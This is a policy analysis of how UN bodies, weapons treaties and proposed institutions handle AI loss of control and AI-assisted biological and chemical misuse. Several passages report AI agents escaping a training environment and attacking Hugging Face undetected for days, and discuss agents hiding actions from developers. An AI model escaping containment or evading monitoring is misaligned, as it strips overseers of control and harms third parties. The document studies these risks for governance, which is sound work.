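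Six months of consultations preceded the Dialogue and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

### How safety became compatibility

The resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue. The submission by CCG (2026), a research centre in Delhi, shows that the UN's consultation form offered safe AI and the interoperability of governance approaches as separate choices. Interoperability here means that different countries' rules can work together. The Dialogue's co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, then grouped the seven subjects into four themes in the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*.

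They gave the safety theme the subtitle "responsible and interoperable approaches". The United Nations later changed this on the Dialogue's website to "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", dropping "responsible", the only word that referred to how developers or governments should behave. The table lists each theme beside the closest of the four points on which the co-chairs saw governments and others converging.

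| Theme | Subjects from the resolution | Closest point of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks |
| AI divides | Gaps in capacity; open-source software, data and models | Investment and cooperation to close the divides |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe AI systems; compatibility of governance approaches | International cooperation and interoperable approaches |
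| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Human rights, especially the protection of children |

The co-chairs had to combine some of the seven subjects to fit them into four sessions, and only AI's implications got a session to itself. The grouping had a drawback for loss of control, because the co-chairs put "robust human oversight", the phrase in the resolution that comes closest to that subject, under human rights, apart from the safety of AI systems. The draft timetable also scheduled those two sessions for the same two hours, so a one-person delegation that cared about keeping agents under control would have had to choose between them.

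There is no sign that any government asked for this. But *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes careful political deliberation to keep all member states on board, including over the design of the themes. Compatibility is an easy subject for them to agree on, since every country can support it without changing its own rules.

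### The morning on safe AI

An official from the UN's intellectual property agency opened the safety session by comparing AI rules to electrical plugs, which differ between countries but work abroad with adapters. *Thematic discussion 3*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session, records almost three hours of discussion with a similar emphasis. All the moderator's questions to the first group of speakers were about interoperability or fragmentation.

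One of the answers that matter for loss of control came from an adviser to the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates, who pointed out that several monitors track AI failures but nobody has a legal duty to report to them. If a system fails in one country, regulators elsewhere may not hear of it before the same failure happens in theirs. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face four days after she spoke.

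She also described gaps in regulation within governments. A state may regulate AI in banking strictly because it already has a banking regulator, but leave another dangerous use alone because no regulator is responsible for it. She thought these gaps were easier to fix than those between countries. The same pattern appears among the international bodies, where subjects with an established institution behind them, such as jobs or data, are easily given a working group.

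Countries can make their rules compatible only if they have rules, and few have binding ones on loss of control or biological misuse. Even where rules exist, matching them can be difficult. An engineer from the technology company Infosys said his firm had tried to use AI to match requirements from different laws and standards, and had found it harder than expected. In one international standard, transparency means being able to explain a model, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. Patient work could connect those two requirements. Leonardo Cervera Navas, of the EU's data protection supervisor, came closest to challenging the adapter model. He argued that flying is safe because the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York, and he wanted some basic rules for AI to apply everywhere too.

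Only one speaker, the *International AI Safety Report*'s lead writer, mentioned weapons. In a few minutes near the end, the speaker warned that AI may lower the barriers to severe attacks, including with biological weapons, and said that making sure people can correct or stop increasingly powerful agents is an urgent problem. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, added that agents can do severe harm before anyone can intervene. The Universal Postal Union took the panel's warning about agents that ignore instructions and applied it to automated decisions about parcels.

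When governments spoke of control, they mostly meant something other than preventing the loss of control of AI. Brazil wanted humans to keep the final say over decisions supported or affected by AI, such as those about jobs, credit and health care. France went further than most, noting that companies were withdrawing models they considered too dangerous to release and calling for independent evaluation before models reach the public.

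Sam Gregory, who leads the human rights organisation WITNESS, objected that the word "safe" makes people think of catastrophic risk, when the most widespread harm is that people can no longer tell what is real. His argument about present harm is reasonable. He made the practical request that governments set up a working group on authentic content before the next Dialogue, but nobody asked for one on loss of control or catastrophic misuse.

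The session's two chairs then summed up. Rebecca Finlay, who heads Partnership on AI, had said at the start that the most severe risks called for precautionary action, but her five closing points were about evidence, a shared baseline, interoperability, inclusion and independent verification. Paula Bogantes Zamora, a Costa Rican minister, listed about ten more points. The closest to loss of control or catastrophic misuse were that rules must adapt to increasingly autonomous AI and that countries should share incident reports.

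### What the co-chairs took from it

López and Tammsaar published their summary of the whole Dialogue on 8 September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's office for digital technologies (UN ODET), lists the summary's points of convergence, which mention neither loss of control nor misuse. The word "risks" appears in them once, in the condition that people weigh AI's opportunities against its risks. One point includes the half of the third theme that dealt with compatibility, but none includes the half on safe systems.

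Child safety fared much better. The co-chairs named it in their point on human rights, and Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) singles it out among the summary's recurring themes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed a child safety pledge in Geneva. Like climate change at GPAI, the issue had a powerful sponsor and involved a harm that every government recognises.

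The four points call for investment, capacity-building and stronger cooperation, and describe the UN as a "distinctive convening platform", but none gives a task to a particular government, company or UN agency. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) make a related complaint about both the Dialogue and the panel: the participants acknowledged many harms but seldom examined which companies and governments were responsible.

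CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* asked the co-chairs to go further and include "red lines", meaning outright prohibitions, in their summary. One was a ban on AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The report listed this ban among its recommendations on human rights, not those on safe AI, so even campaigners who wanted governments to act on catastrophic misuse placed it under a different theme from the one the lead writer had used. The points of convergence include no prohibitions.

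By contrast, the scientific report that governments had received the day before the safety session included both loss of control and catastrophic misuse in its executive summary, in a paragraph on catastrophic outcomes. Finlay recalled that Guterres had also called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify them. But the panel had made no recommendations to governments, and the Dialogue's co-chairs could record only what a very large and divided meeting seemed to agree on.

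### Many agencies, and a group to coordinate them

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, described gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. The body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. It also warned that poor coordination could lead to disconnected and incompatible rules. The scientific panel and the Dialogue both grew out of its proposals, and its findings probably help explain why compatibility was so prominent in Geneva.

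Better coordination helps when two organisations are doing related work without talking to each other, but it adds little when neither is doing the work, because it doesn't make either of them responsible for it.

The UN's agencies coordinate through the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which the telecommunications agency ITU and the cultural agency UNESCO jointly lead. When governments set up the Scientific Panel, they did not want the UN's digital office to run its secretariat alone, so they turned to the wider range of agencies in this group. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that they did this because donors are giving less, which leads agencies to fight over mandates, lobby governments to favour their own and sometimes interpret the rules to suit themselves.

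No agency claimed loss of control as its subject at the safety session, though if Oweke is right, one might have been expected to claim a subject so prominent. The head of the World Meteorological Organization described 150 years of exchanging weather data and checking forecasts against what happened. This model works well for frequent events but poorly for disasters that have not yet occurred. Other agencies also spoke from their own fields. In the same week, ITU held the first meeting of a commission of heads of state and technology executives. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

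### What governments want from the Dialogue

The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who stressed adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. Aneja and Gupta describe the country as outside the Dialogue or at its edge. It prefers to handle dangerous models at home, through security agencies and voluntary arrangements. Tanner and colleagues explain that an executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for identifying the most advanced models and invited developers to give the government access to them up to 30 days before release.

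China supports a larger role for international institutions. In Shanghai later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before. Experts at a meeting that Brookings helped organise that month noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and some thought the organisation was largely for show. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before there was evidence of AGI. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, emphasises access to AI and children's safety. It mentions neither loss of control nor catastrophic misuse, though a news report is not a statement of policy.

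Many developing countries value the Dialogue because they have a seat in it. Brazil wanted developing countries to help make the rules, not merely follow them. Pakistan objected that a few states and companies define safety through national institutes in which most of the world has no voice, and asked for norms made under the UN. It also argued that a country can't trust a system it can't test, so the ability to evaluate AI is part of safety. That argument is a better answer to the supposed choice between capacity and safety than most speakers gave. Every government has a strong interest in knowing what an attacker could learn from a model, but one that can't test models depends on what a developer or a foreign institute tells it.

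### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. Its co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will contribute to a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first promised to create the Dialogue.

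So far the Dialogue does poorly on the four checks for both risks. Its mandate covers the risks only in part, through the words "safe" and "human oversight". It has no standing groups, because each theme was a session that ended the same day. Speakers raised both risks, but the safety session produced no study or guideline on either. Governments attended, which many expert groups cannot count on, but they did not have to respond.

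The common understandings could improve the first answer if governments named the risks in them, and the review could then assign responsibility for the work. The new co-chairs will also have the panel's brief on OpenAI's agents, which did not exist in July. Finlay (2026) described the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks as already existing in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, published in *Fortune* on 21 September, the day the panel released that brief. Much of the material does exist, for example in the Hiroshima code and the EU's code of practice, but consensus among more than 160 governments tends to favour uncontroversial subjects.

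Some want to go further. The Stack, a technology news site, sees signs that UN leaders will push for governments to start considering a treaty in New York. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to separate documented harms from questions that need more discussion, and to seek enforceable obligations on the documented harms. Those would include deepfakes and surveillance, but biological misuse would probably be left for discussion because the evidence for it comes mostly from tests rather than from victims.

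There may be few chances left to discuss it, because the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more meeting of the Dialogue.

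## Biological and chemical misuse between AI bodies and weapons bodies

Governments limited both the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to civilian AI. Biological and chemical weapons have their own treaties and meetings, but the weapons bodies do not fully cover what the AI bodies leave out. They only partly cover AI models that help a group build chemical weapons, and barely cover those that help build biological ones.

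### How the military exclusion grew

The limit to non-military AI became stricter while governments negotiated resolution 79/325. In June 2025, the UN General Assembly's second revised draft used the words "non-military domain" only to describe the 2024 Global Digital Compact. In the third revision, also from June, negotiators wrote that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. By 17 July, the draft also limited "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the General Assembly kept that wording when it adopted the resolution in August.

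If its mandate had focused on civilian AI without excluding military AI, the panel could have followed a risk into military AI when necessary, but the final wording does not allow that. The drafts don't show which governments wanted the change. Governments clearly excluded military AI on purpose, but there is no sign that they had terrorists in mind.

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that malicious use of chemical and biological technologies falls outside its mandate "to the extent" that it concerns the military domain. The panel kept misuse by non-state actors within its mandate, as one of its open scientific questions.

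The mandate therefore covers a cult that uses a commercial model to work on a pathogen, but not an army that does the same. If a government helps the cult, the panel could study what the cult got from the model, but presumably not what the government supplied. Even state programmes can be hard to classify. The Soviet Union, for example, ran much of its biological weapons work through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

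The boundary also depends on who is behind an attack, which investigators often learn last. The panel could start work on a case that appeared to involve a small group, then have to stop when evidence of a state sponsor emerged.

The exclusion restricts the study of models themselves less. A test of whether a model gives expert laboratory instructions has the same result whoever asks the questions, so the panel can draw on such research. The panel can't examine how a government with trained staff and secret facilities would use those instructions, although governments are the users best equipped to act on them.

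### A biological treaty with no science body

The panel can sensibly leave state programmes alone because the Biological Weapons Convention has banned them since 1975. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a meeting of the convention's members on 7 December 2026 that it has no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also warned that AI and biotechnology are making it easier to obtain the means to develop such weapons. The convention's permanent staff is a small Implementation Support Unit, which organises meetings and circulates documents.

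Guterres was speaking to a working group that governments set up in 2022 to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention "in all its aspects", according to the decision quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The group has seven subjects, including scientific developments, verification, and national laws. AI isn't one of them, which is unsurprising because governments chose the list within weeks of ChatGPT's release, but it fits easily under scientific developments.

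The group's most relevant project is a science advisory mechanism. Under the draft, independent experts would sit on a small Reporting Committee, and a Review Group would report to the member states every year. Temporary working groups could study particular subjects. According to CBW Events, governments would pay for the committee's experts from their compulsory dues and could contribute voluntarily to the temporary groups. Richard Guthrie, who publishes as CBW Events, has written daily accounts of the convention's meetings since 2006.

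The negotiations have been slow. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the working group ended its seventh session in December 2025 without a final report and scheduled an extra session for February. In February delegates still could not agree on how to create the temporary groups, CBW Events reports. They settled this in August, along with the schedule for reports. By the end of that session they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December and is due to end on 11 December (UNODA, the UN's disarmament office), so delegates could agree on the mechanism or lose it by then.

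The delegates are divided over issues other than AI. The science mechanism is politically tied to a second mechanism on international cooperation and aid, and delegates have reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other. Disputes about trade sanctions or about who may donate to the aid fund can therefore delay scientific advice. The working group decides by consensus. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States resisted letting non-members of the convention, such as the EU, pay into the fund. Agreement on individual paragraphs is provisional, so governments need not stand by it if the whole report fails.

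The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by mentioning recent reports of AI-designed viruses unlike any seen in nature, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. He wants the convention's 2027 Review Conference to put the group's decisions into effect immediately, because the one after that is not until 2032.

If the talks fail, Guthrie finds it hard to see what the 2027 conference could achieve. A few individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better, and Guthrie considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice. The protocol might suit investigations of attacks, but it doesn't ban developing the weapons, which is where an AI model would help.

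Success would give the convention a place to study AI. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has already discussed with the support unit how to design a lasting mechanism (UNIDIR, 2026). The mechanism would advise governments, but nothing in the reported text would let its experts test a model before release or see a developer's results.

### The chemical weapons organisation studies AI

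The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the inspectors and scientific advisers that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. In 2025 it ran a temporary working group on AI with 15 members, including employees of Google DeepMind and Chemical.AI, a chemistry software company. The EU and the United States paid for the work, and China hosted one of the three main meetings.

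The group's mandate, set out in its final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is more specific about weapons than most in international AI governance. The director-general asked the members to find "red flags" that could reveal misuse of AI, consider how AI might affect verification, and identify existing safeguards that could prevent misuse.

The members examined software that plans how to make a molecule by working backwards from the target to its ingredients. Some of these services accept requests without thoroughly checking who is making them. The report also cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, including some related to known chemical weapons.

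Somebody still has to make a predicted molecule before it can be used as a weapon, and remote laboratories could make that easier. Customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiment, so in principle a person could design and produce a complex compound without touching the ingredients. The OPCW's group warns that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may then give only a partial picture.

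The report comes close to discussing loss of control in a passage on AI agents that pursue broad goals for long periods with little guidance. The members also count accidents and excessive trust in automated results as misuse. If an agent made a dangerous compound in an automated laboratory without anyone intending it, the OPCW would therefore take an interest because of the compound, not because people had lost control of the agent.

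The group made 16 recommendations. Seven are about how the OPCW could use AI itself, for example to process governments' declarations or train inspectors. Those that deal most directly with AI tools are modest:

- The OPCW should keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, and make them aware of the risks.
- It should draw up signs of misuse that national authorities can recognise, such as unusual patterns of queries or anonymous access for sensitive requests.
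- It should use AI to look for new routes to chemical weapons, particularly routes that rely on uncontrolled ingredients.

National authorities may know what a suspicious series of queries looks like, but only the company running the software sees the queries. The authorities would therefore need companies' cooperation to detect misuse.

The list of vendors may also miss the most widely used models. It would cover specialised chemistry software, but the group's report warns that people can also misuse large language models. The group drafted that report with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model whose developer, Anthropic, would not obviously be on the list.

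The members discuss stronger measures that vendors could adopt, including identity checks, filters that block prohibited chemicals, and pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities. Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026) explain in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* that the group kept to scientific and technical questions and left political considerations to the director-general and member governments.

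The group's mandate ended in December 2025. Its members recommended that monitoring continue through staff, expert meetings or smaller groups of scientific advisers. The OPCW has also created a post for an AI adviser, which Germany welcomed in the *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026). An adviser can keep attention on the subject, but the statement emphasises AI's value for finding patterns in data, so the post may be as much about using AI as about preventing its misuse.

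### Materials, laboratories and models

The weapons treaties mainly regulate substances and the places where people make them. The table compares what the main bodies may do at each point.

| Body | A pathogen or toxic chemical | A laboratory or factory | An AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Bans it as a weapon, but cannot verify compliance | Governments exchange information; no inspections | Members may discuss it as a scientific development |
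| OPCW | Bans it as a weapon and tracks listed chemicals | Inspects declared sites | Staff may study it, contact the vendor and describe signs of misuse |
| UN Scientific Panel | Reviews research on civilian AI | Reviews research on civilian AI | Reviews research, but does no testing |
| EU AI Office | No role | No role | May demand information and restrict sales |

The AI Office is the only body in the table with power over AI models, but it has no authority over pathogens. The OPCW has authority over chemicals but not over models. A member government could pass a law on AI models as part of carrying out its duties under either weapons convention, but neither convention specifies what such a law should require.

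It is particularly unclear how the biological convention applies when a state supports a group. A government that gave the group a pathogen for use as a weapon would violate the convention's ban on transfers. It is harder to say whether giving the group access to an AI model that could help it would also be a violation, since a general-purpose model is neither a pathogen nor equipment designed to use one.

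### Control over force and control over AI

If the Scientific Panel can't consider military AI, the UN's talks on that subject might fill the gap. Governments have held formal expert talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, under a treaty on conventional weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. The talks mainly address how much human judgement an attack requires and who is responsible when a weapon kills the wrong people.

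This kind of control differs from the kind at issue in loss of control. A commander might approve every target and still be unable to recall a drone after launch, while an agent could escape from a defence ministry's computer laboratory without ever gaining access to a weapon. The two concerns overlap when people can't stop an armed system, but the Geneva talks were not set up to study how an AI system acquires its own goals or hides its actions from its developers.

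The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, and stresses responsible use. The life cycle presumably includes development and testing, when an AI agent could escape. But affirming that the law applies doesn't tell a ministry how to contain an agent, or require it to report an escape.

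The exclusion therefore affects loss of control as well as misuse. The panel could study the agents that escaped from OpenAI, a private company, but not a similar agent that escaped from an army's test environment. The talks on autonomous weapons would barely cover that case unless the agent controlled a weapon.

### Following the weapon case

In the weapon case, information has to pass between organisations several times, and it can get stuck at each handover.

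| Stage | Who knows first | Who needs to know next | What may prevent the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group questions the model | The developer | Police or security services | The weapons conventions place duties on governments, not directly on companies |
| It orders materials or laboratory time | Suppliers | National regulators | Each supplier may see a harmless part of the plan |
| Police uncover the plot | The investigating country | Other governments and the developer | Secrecy about sources and methods |
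| People fall ill | Hospitals and health ministries | Weapons investigators | A deliberate outbreak may at first look natural |
| A government alleges an attack | Members of the biological convention | Independent investigators | The convention has no verification body |
| Evidence points to a state sponsor | Governments | Scientists studying the AI model | The Scientific Panel's military exclusion |

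The first handover is the most valuable because it comes before anyone is hurt. It also depends most on the developer, which has to notice the conversation, recognise that it is dangerous, and decide whom to tell. If users run a model with published weights on their own computers, the developer never sees the conversation.

Once people fall ill, the World Health Organization (WHO) and national health ministries would take over much of the work. They need samples and genetic data quickly, whether or not the outbreak is deliberate. Governments are still negotiating a system for sharing both, as an annex to the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, and aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The system would speed up vaccines and tests, but it would not show what the model had contributed.

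That question could easily remain unanswered. If the model was on sale in Europe, the EU's AI Office could put the question to its developer, and a national AI safety institute could test the model. Neither has to send its findings to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, whose support unit has no evident capacity to assess them. Weapons specialists who learn that a certain kind of advice is dangerous also have no agreed channel for warning every developer. The OPCW's proposed contacts with software companies could provide one for chemistry, but there is no equivalent for biology.

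If the group were making a chemical weapon instead, the early stages would look much the same, but afterwards governments could turn to the OPCW, which has inspectors, laboratories and some knowledge of AI. The OPCW would also have a role if the group chose a toxin such as ricin, since both the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions cover toxins.

### Does misuse already have an owner?

There is a good argument that these handovers matter less than they seem to, because the world already has institutions that deal with weapons whatever tools people use to make them. Someone who plans a poisoning with a chatbot breaks the same laws as someone who plans it with a textbook. Police look for attackers, health agencies treat victims, and two widely accepted treaties ban the weapons. Guthrie gives the biological convention much of the credit for such weapons spreading less widely than many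 people feared.

The OPCW has a permanent duty to report on its contribution to fighting terrorism. Its director-general submitted the yearly note in March 2026, under decisions the Executive Council took in 2010 and 2017 (OPCW, 2026). The 2017 decision specifically addresses chemical weapons in the hands of non-state actors, so a council of governments receives regular reports on that threat. The UN has no similar arrangement for loss of control. No treaty prohibits an AI system from escaping, and there may be no culprit for the police to find.

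This argument is convincing for chemical weapons as a whole but weaker for AI's part in making them. The OPCW's AI group had a mandate that named misuse and a director-general who could act on its advice, so it passes the first and fourth checks. It only partly passes the other two, because it was temporary and misuse took up only part of its report. The biological working group does worse because its mandate covers new science without naming AI, it may discuss AI but doesn't have to, and the mechanism that would produce regular studies does not yet exist.

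The older institutions also relied on expertise being scarce without anyone having to restrict it. Making these weapons takes practical skill, and few people who want to kill large numbers of strangers have it, so treaties and export controls could concentrate on materials and equipment. If AI makes expertise easier to get, preventing attacks will depend more on those controls, and the organisations that run them need to know how much help current models give.

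Large cyber attacks, one of the main forms of catastrophic misuse, are another exception because neither weapons convention covers them. Police and cybersecurity agencies would respond, just as the FBI became involved after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Breaking into computers is a crime whatever the tool, so by the same reasoning existing authorities were already responsible for the escape case too. But criminal investigators look for an offence and an offender, and would not normally examine how a developer trains its agents.

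## Proposals for giving these risks an owner

Four main proposals aim to make someone responsible for addressing loss of control and catastrophic misuse. Governments could create one central body for AI, or assign severe risks to a group or a single expert within an existing body. They could appoint a coordinator to check every body's programme for gaps. They could also agree on limits in advance, so that a breach triggers action regardless of who notices it.

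### One central body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) weighed the case for a central body using the history of trade and environmental treaties. Governments were still negotiating what became GPAI at the time. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution handles the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

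A central body would have more power than several separate ones. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules, and an AI body with similar standing to the WTO could make other organisations take account of severe risks. Taking part would also cost less. When many bodies cover a subject, governments pay for several secretariats and participants send delegates to many meetings, which poorer countries and campaign groups can least afford. Each body also has to find its own machine learning experts, who are in high demand.

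On the other hand, central bodies take a long time to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to agree to a 38 per cent cut. Cihon and colleagues expect talks on AI to be particularly slow because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments do.

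A central body can also be brittle once it exists. Lobbyists have only one institution to win over. If the body fails publicly, governments may lose confidence in better proposals that come later, and if it survives without achieving much, it may block them. For this reason, Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Strict rules also discourage countries from joining. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later left.

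The three authors don't take a side. They think a well-designed body with a manageable set of linked issues could be worth having, and a body for the two severe risks alone would fit that description better than one for all of AI.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares four models for such institutions. Its eleven authors include Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

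| Model | Main task | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific consensus on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate panel | Political pressure; little research to draw on |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | The international agencies for civil aviation and atomic energy | Slow standards; persuading states to join |
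| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Spreading dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research on a large scale | The physics laboratory CERN | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from developers |

The UN's Scientific Panel now does much of what the commission would have done. Of the four proposed bodies, only the governance organisation could fully own a risk, because it could set rules and check whether countries followed them. Its checks could range from asking for self-reports to inspecting large data centres.

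In the escape case, the organisation could already have set standards for containing agents during tests, and the victim's government would know where to complain. But the civil aviation agency mainly checks how governments regulate, and an AI body on that model could do little if the developer's government had not joined. In the weapon case, the organisation could set standards for testing models for biological misuse before release. Ho and colleagues point out that models at the frontier a year ago are already widely available, so older models would be harder to deal with. The organisation would also have to employ weapons specialists, or the gap between them and the AI experts would remain.

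### A named group or a rapporteur

Adding the task to an existing body would be cheaper than creating a new one. Brookings estimated in 2024 that a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. That is a small sum, but governments usually have to take it from other spending or accept it from donors who attach conditions. Brookings therefore advised the UN to use or adapt a body with a proven record.

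The Oxford proposal for the UN panel, by Morse and colleagues, for example, included a working group on capabilities and risks and a seat on the panel's main committee for an "AI Risk Expert", who could chair that group. This role is similar to that of a rapporteur, a person whom a body appoints to follow one subject and report on it. If the panel did not mention biological weapons for a year, governments would know whom to ask.

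The General Assembly did not adopt the plan, but the panel's members could still set up a group on severe risks without asking any government. They could also close it, so the duty to cover these risks would be secure only if governments wrote it into the panel's terms of reference.

After an escape, such a group would have to study what happened, as the panel chose to do this year. It would also have to return to the subject the following year, even if no other agent had escaped. The group would make a bigger difference in the weapon case because the panel has not yet produced a study mainly about misuse. But it would not have the developer's records or the evidence police were keeping secret. Morse and colleagues suggested that the panel meet an industry council at least three times a year, since companies may share more when meetings are regular. A company could still decide not to mention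 a dangerous conversation with one of its models.

### A coordinator who looks for gaps

Cihon and colleagues recommend monitoring the existing bodies before deciding whether to centralise. Researchers would examine whether the bodies' rules conflict, and whether the bodies act to complement one another and fill gaps on their own initiative. They would survey experts, map the links between organisations, and use software to compare documents. The OECD's AI observatory or the board that coordinates the UN's agencies could review the results regularly. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues counted AI-enabled cyber warfare and machines that outperform people at every task among the problems that international law did not clearly cover.

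Software can find contradictions more easily than omissions. Two work programmes that both leave out biological misuse don't conflict, so a coordinator would need a list of risks to check them against. The *International AI Safety Report* or the EU's code could supply one.

Refrigerant gases illustrate how a risk can cross the boundary between two treaties. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in place of gases that destroy ozone. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but they are potent greenhouse gases, and other agreements covered climate change. The UN Environment Programme had no authority to settle the matter, because environmental treaties don't have to defer to it when they overlap. Governments took almost three decades to agree on the Kigali Amendment, which resolved the conflict, and they gave themselves a long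 time to carry it out.

GPAI's drug discovery project similarly overlooked misuse. A coordinator could have raised either problem early. But only the members of the ozone treaty could solve the HFC problem, because they had the power to change their own rules. Coordination works better when the request comes from someone with standing. According to Cihon and colleagues, several organisations have tried to cut greenhouse gas emissions within their own fields, often because the members of the UN climate treaty asked them to.

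A coordinator would help most in the weapon case, where weapons bodies and AI bodies can fail to pass information to each other. It could ask in advance who would warn developers about a newly discovered kind of dangerous advice, and say publicly if nobody would. In the escape case, it could point out that few countries have a right to be told about an incident at a foreign developer, but it could not give them that right.

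It is also hard to say who should do the job. The UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI covers only UN agencies, while the EU's AI Office and the Network of AI safety institutes, which know more about advanced models, are outside the UN. An agency that found a gap might claim it even if it were unsuited to the work, given the rivalry over mandates that Tony Oweke described for the Council on Foreign Relations.

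### Limits agreed in advance

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable limits to what AI may do and what people may do with it. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, announced the call at the General Assembly. If governments agreed on such limits, a victim, a regulator or a journalist could point to a breach, whichever working group covered the subject.

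With less than a month to go, governments are still discussing whether to negotiate. The closest any of them has come is a British plan, described in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs it in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails:

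- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The list covers loss of control well but is vaguer about misuse. G20 leaders will not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

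On the day Burnham spoke, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits of their own. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for restricting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say OpenAI's pause in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

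*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if a company did not. Governments left similar questions open when they promised in Seoul to work on thresholds.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This general score can't show whether a test environment is secure or whether a model will refuse to help a terrorist. OpenAI also suggests that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more relevant to the escape case. OpenAI may already have crossed that threshold in July, when it failed for days to detect its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But someone would have to declare that the threshold had been crossed, and the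 developer has both the best information and the strongest reason not to disclose it.

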